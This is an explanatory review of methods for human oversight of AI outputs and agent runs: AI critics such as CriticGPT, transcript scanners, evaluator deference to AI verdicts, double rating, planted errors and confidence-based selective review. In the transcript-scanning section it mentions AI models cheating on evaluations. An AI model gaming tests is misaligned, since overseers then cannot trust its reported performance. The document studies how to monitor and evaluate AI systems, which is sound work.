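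Chen and colleagues built a display that flags suspect steps in a model's written reasoning. It checks factual claims against web searches and translates logical steps into formulas that a program can test. The display also flags claims when web sources conflict or are missing, so users have to recognise and dismiss false alarms. The evidence that it helps comes from two case studies and interviews with 16 users, which can't show how many errors the users would have found without it.

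### AI critics

The best-known test of AI help for evaluators used programs from single chat answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes passages from a program and comments on their faults. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, they asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

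Other contractors then reviewed the programs without AI help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, but they found far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT or even ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and to the difficulty of some bugs.

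One of CriticGPT's comments identified a flaw in a program that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir2".

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The assisted contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. They also caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution seems to have been removing false objections.

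Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. The researchers therefore searched over 28 candidate texts per program and selected critiques by

score = reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favours longer critiques, so developers can choose how many false objections they will tolerate for each extra bug found. But all the test programs contained a known bug, so the study doesn't show how often an invented bug would lead someone to reject a correct program.

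CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. Most of that data was unrelated to programming.

No published experiment appears to have compared how accurately people judge full agent runs with and without an AI critic. In Rosset and colleagues' study, evaluators changed many verdicts after reading an automated judge's reasons, but nobody independently checked the new verdicts.

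### Lists of doubts without a verdict

Dekoninck and colleagues gave their proof graders lists of possible gaps. This is a milder form of help, because the model that wrote the lists was told not to give a verdict. Graders reported that the lists made them faster and better at detecting errors, but these were their own impressions.

The researchers introduced the lists after several hundred proofs and saw no significant change in how often graders agreed with the model's verdicts, but this comparison could easily miss a small effect. For example, if the model were wrong about 15% of proofs and graders about 5%, with independent mistakes, lists that reduced the graders' errors to 2% would raise agreement only from 81.5% to 83.6%. A few hundred proofs from before the change are too few to detect that rise, and a small increase in deference to the model would be just as hard to detect.

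Such lists might work well for agent runs, since Wang and colleagues found that most failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the agent's error. In one run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An aid could show the renaming next to the agent's reports that it was still waiting for Alex, so that an evaluator could quickly confirm the mistake. Nobody appears to have tested such an aid with human evaluators.

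### Searching thousands of transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has used AI tools to search transcripts for cases of models cheating in its tests. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators on how to build such tools. Evaluators first prepare the records, then design a scanner to search for a particular behaviour, and repeatedly test and revise it. The UK institute and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source program for this work.

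CAISI does not report how many cases scanners miss or how accurate people are when they use scanners. Misses are difficult to measure when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a scanner flags 80 of them along with 200 harmless ones. Evaluators then have only 280 transcripts to read, but the 9,720 unflagged transcripts still contain 20 cases. If evaluators also read 300 of those at random, they are slightly more likely than not to find none of the 20.

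### Deference to an AI's verdict

An aid that gives a verdict can also lead evaluators to repeat its mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*). The study concerned marks for school exercises, not agent runs.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 in versions with four right answers and 2 in versions with one. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or an AI.

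| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers left more of the error in the harsh mark uncorrected when they believed that an AI had made it. The paper's headline figure is that the uncorrected error was 22% larger, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences between teachers. The averages in the table differ by about 14%. For the lenient mark, the label made no statistically significant difference.

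A teacher who left the suggested 5 unchanged would have been three points from the fair mark. Teachers were on average more than a point from it even when the suggestion came from a colleague and the checklist gave the answer. The suggested mark may have influenced them regardless of who made it, but the study can't show this because every teacher saw a suggestion. A registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, includes a group that sees no suggested mark. Other groups see an AI's mark with or without its reasons, and for some exercises the researchers vary whether the AI is right. The registry lists the trial as in development.

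Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh mark because they saw the AI as competent and responsible for its decisions. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because teachers answered the questions about competence after grading, and on average they rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both scenarios.

If evaluators of agent runs behave like these teachers, they will be most likely to defer to judges that are too strict. The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built errs mainly by being too strict. A fair verdict on a long run is also harder to work out than a mark from a checklist, so evaluators might defer more.

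### A blind first verdict

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers judge independently before seeing an agent's recommendation. If reviewers then see the recommendation and judge again, researchers who know the right answers can count the mistakes it helped correct and the correct judgments it led them to abandon.

Suppose an evaluator judges 400 runs and gets 300 right, while an automated judge gets 340 right. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 130 runs. The judge is right in 85 of these and the evaluator in 45. The final result depends on what the evaluator does after seeing the judge's view:

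| Evaluator's response to disagreement | Mistakes corrected | Right verdicts given up | Final accuracy | Judge's agreement with the final labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every verdict | 0 of 85 | 0 of 45 | 75% | 67.5% |
| Always follows the judge | 85 of 85 | 45 of 45 | 85% | 100% |
| Checks the evidence and decides correctly 80% of the time | 68 of 85 | 9 of 45 | 90% | 87% |

Always following the judge makes this evaluator more accurate, because the judge is better at the task, but the evaluator then adds nothing to the judge's verdicts. The evaluator who checks the evidence is more accurate than either the judge or an unaided evaluator. To separate the judge's effect from the benefit of a second reading, researchers would also need a group that evaluates the runs again without seeing the judge's view.

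The last column shows why labels made with AI help are a doubtful standard for testing AI judges. The judge's true accuracy is 85% in every row, yet it looks perfect when scored against labels from the evaluator who always follows it. The blind labels make the judge look worse than it is, because the evaluator's own mistakes count against it. The third set of labels gives a figure close to 85%, but a researcher who sees only the labels can't tell whether the evaluator checked the evidence or deferred to the judge.

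*HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with people, plans to check its automated judge against separate human labels. Two people will independently label each sampled item using the judge's rubric, and a third will settle disagreements. Dekoninck and colleagues withheld the lists of possible gaps from graders in experiments where a model chose the best of several proofs, because the same kind of model would otherwise have influenced both the choice and its grade.

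### Specific criteria and second readers

Specific criteria help evaluators apply the same standard. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, counts an agent as abstaining even if it completes the safe parts of a task, as long as it blocks the problematic step. Three annotators labelled 200 responses, and all three agreed on 91.5% of them. However, they were all authors of the paper, and no comparison group worked from only a general instruction, so it is unclear how much the criteria contributed to this agreement.

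A trial run can show where criteria are unclear. Dekoninck and colleagues had four experienced graders judge about 300 proofs, around 35% of them twice, and then improved the instructions. Clearer criteria can settle whether a gap in a proof counts as an error, but only if the grader notices the gap.

Having two evaluators rate each run independently, with an adjudicator settling disagreements, can catch some of the errors that one evaluator overlooks. Suppose each evaluator accepts 40% of flawed runs, and their mistakes are independent. If the adjudicator always decides correctly, a flawed run is accepted only when both evaluators accept it, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). A majority vote of three such evaluators would accept 35.2% of flawed runs. The adjudicator has an advantage over a third voter because the evaluator who rejected the run can point to a specific problem.

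The 16% figure holds only if the adjudicator is always right and the two evaluators don't tend to miss the same errors. The procedure also takes a lot of work, because if 80% of runs are sound, the two evaluators disagree on 24% of all runs. Studies of agent runs often use double rating, but none appears to have measured how much more accurate the final verdicts are than one evaluator's.

### Planted errors and accountability

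Planting errors can show what a whole panel of evaluators misses. Planted errors are not always easier to see than natural ones. In McAleese and colleagues' study, the inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average than bugs people had already found in ChatGPT's work.

Long runs also limit how many planted errors an evaluator can be tested on. If someone misses 10 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate is about 27% to 73%. Even this rough estimate takes ten hours if each run contains one planted error and takes 30 minutes to review.

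Telling evaluators which planted errors they missed might also train them, since feedback seemed to help the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Planting errors would make errors less rare, which could help evaluators stay alert. Nobody appears to have tested either effect on agent trajectories.

Evaluators might check more carefully if they had to answer for errors they missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises organisations to name the person responsible for each consequential decision, such as approving a change or contacting a customer. But a penalty can change verdicts without making anyone better at finding errors. Suppose an evaluator loses m points for accepting a flawed run and f points for rejecting a sound one. To lose as few points as possible, the evaluator should reject a run whenever the probability that it is flawed exceeds

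f / (m + f)

If missed errors and false alarms are penalized equally, an evaluator minimizes the expected penalty by rejecting any run that is more than 50% likely to contain an error. If missed errors are penalized nine times as heavily, this threshold falls to 10%, and the evaluator will reject many sound runs. That may be sensible before an agent deletes a database, but the heavier penalty makes verdicts more accurate only if it also leads to better checking.

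The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment earned more for correct verdicts but still made many mistakes. The experiment had no comparison group without this incentive, so the incentive may still have helped somewhat. No published experiment appears to have tested whether holding evaluators accountable for what they miss makes them more accurate on long agent runs.

### Reviewing only some of the runs

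When people can't review everything carefully, they can focus on the cases most likely to need careful review. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that people need to review a software change only if it is contested, exceeds the agent's authority or carries serious risk. It also warns that people who handle only rare, difficult cases may lose the routine practice they need to handle those cases well.

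Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, estimated how much work selective review could save. Sixteen agents audited 750 medical cases, each by searching a patient's record to answer a clinical question, such as whether the patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent also stated how confident it was. Under the review rule, answers above a chosen confidence level pass automatically and the rest go to a clinician. The share of correct results is

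c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers that pass without review, a is the accuracy of those answers and h is the accuracy of the clinicians on the rest.

The researchers used half of the cases to choose each agent's confidence level, aiming for 81% correct results to leave a margin. On the other half, they required the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of correct results to be at least 76%.

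| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Correct among the half of answers with the highest confidence | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Cases for human review under the 76% requirement | 39.2% | 29.6% |

The two agents were almost equally accurate, but Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. As a result, its answers needed review in 111 of the 375 test cases, compared with 147 for GPT-5.4.

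Chatrath and colleagues did not compare selective review with random review. By their formula, random review would have needed to cover about 48% of GPT-5.4's cases and 49% of Claude Sonnet 5's to reach 81%. Choosing cases by confidence therefore seems to have reduced the share of cases reviewed by roughly 9 and 19 percentage points, respectively.

However, these results assume that clinicians are right 90% of the time (h = 90%). The researchers did not measure this, and the clinicians may be less accurate if the cases sent for review are harder than average. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 81% target implies an accuracy of about 77% among the answers that passed without review. If clinicians got only 60% of the cases they reviewed right, the combined accuracy would be about 72%, no better than the agent alone.

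Selective review also depends on a useful warning signal, and a more accurate agent does not necessarily provide one. Across the 16 agents, accuracy was almost uncorrelated (−0.12) with how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and its lowest workable setting sent every case to a clinician.

Even a fairly good confidence signal misses some mistakes. Of the half of its answers that Claude Sonnet 5 was most confident about, about 16% were wrong, and all of those would have been accepted without review. An organisation using this method would also have to review a random sample of the accepted cases to estimate how many of them are wrong.
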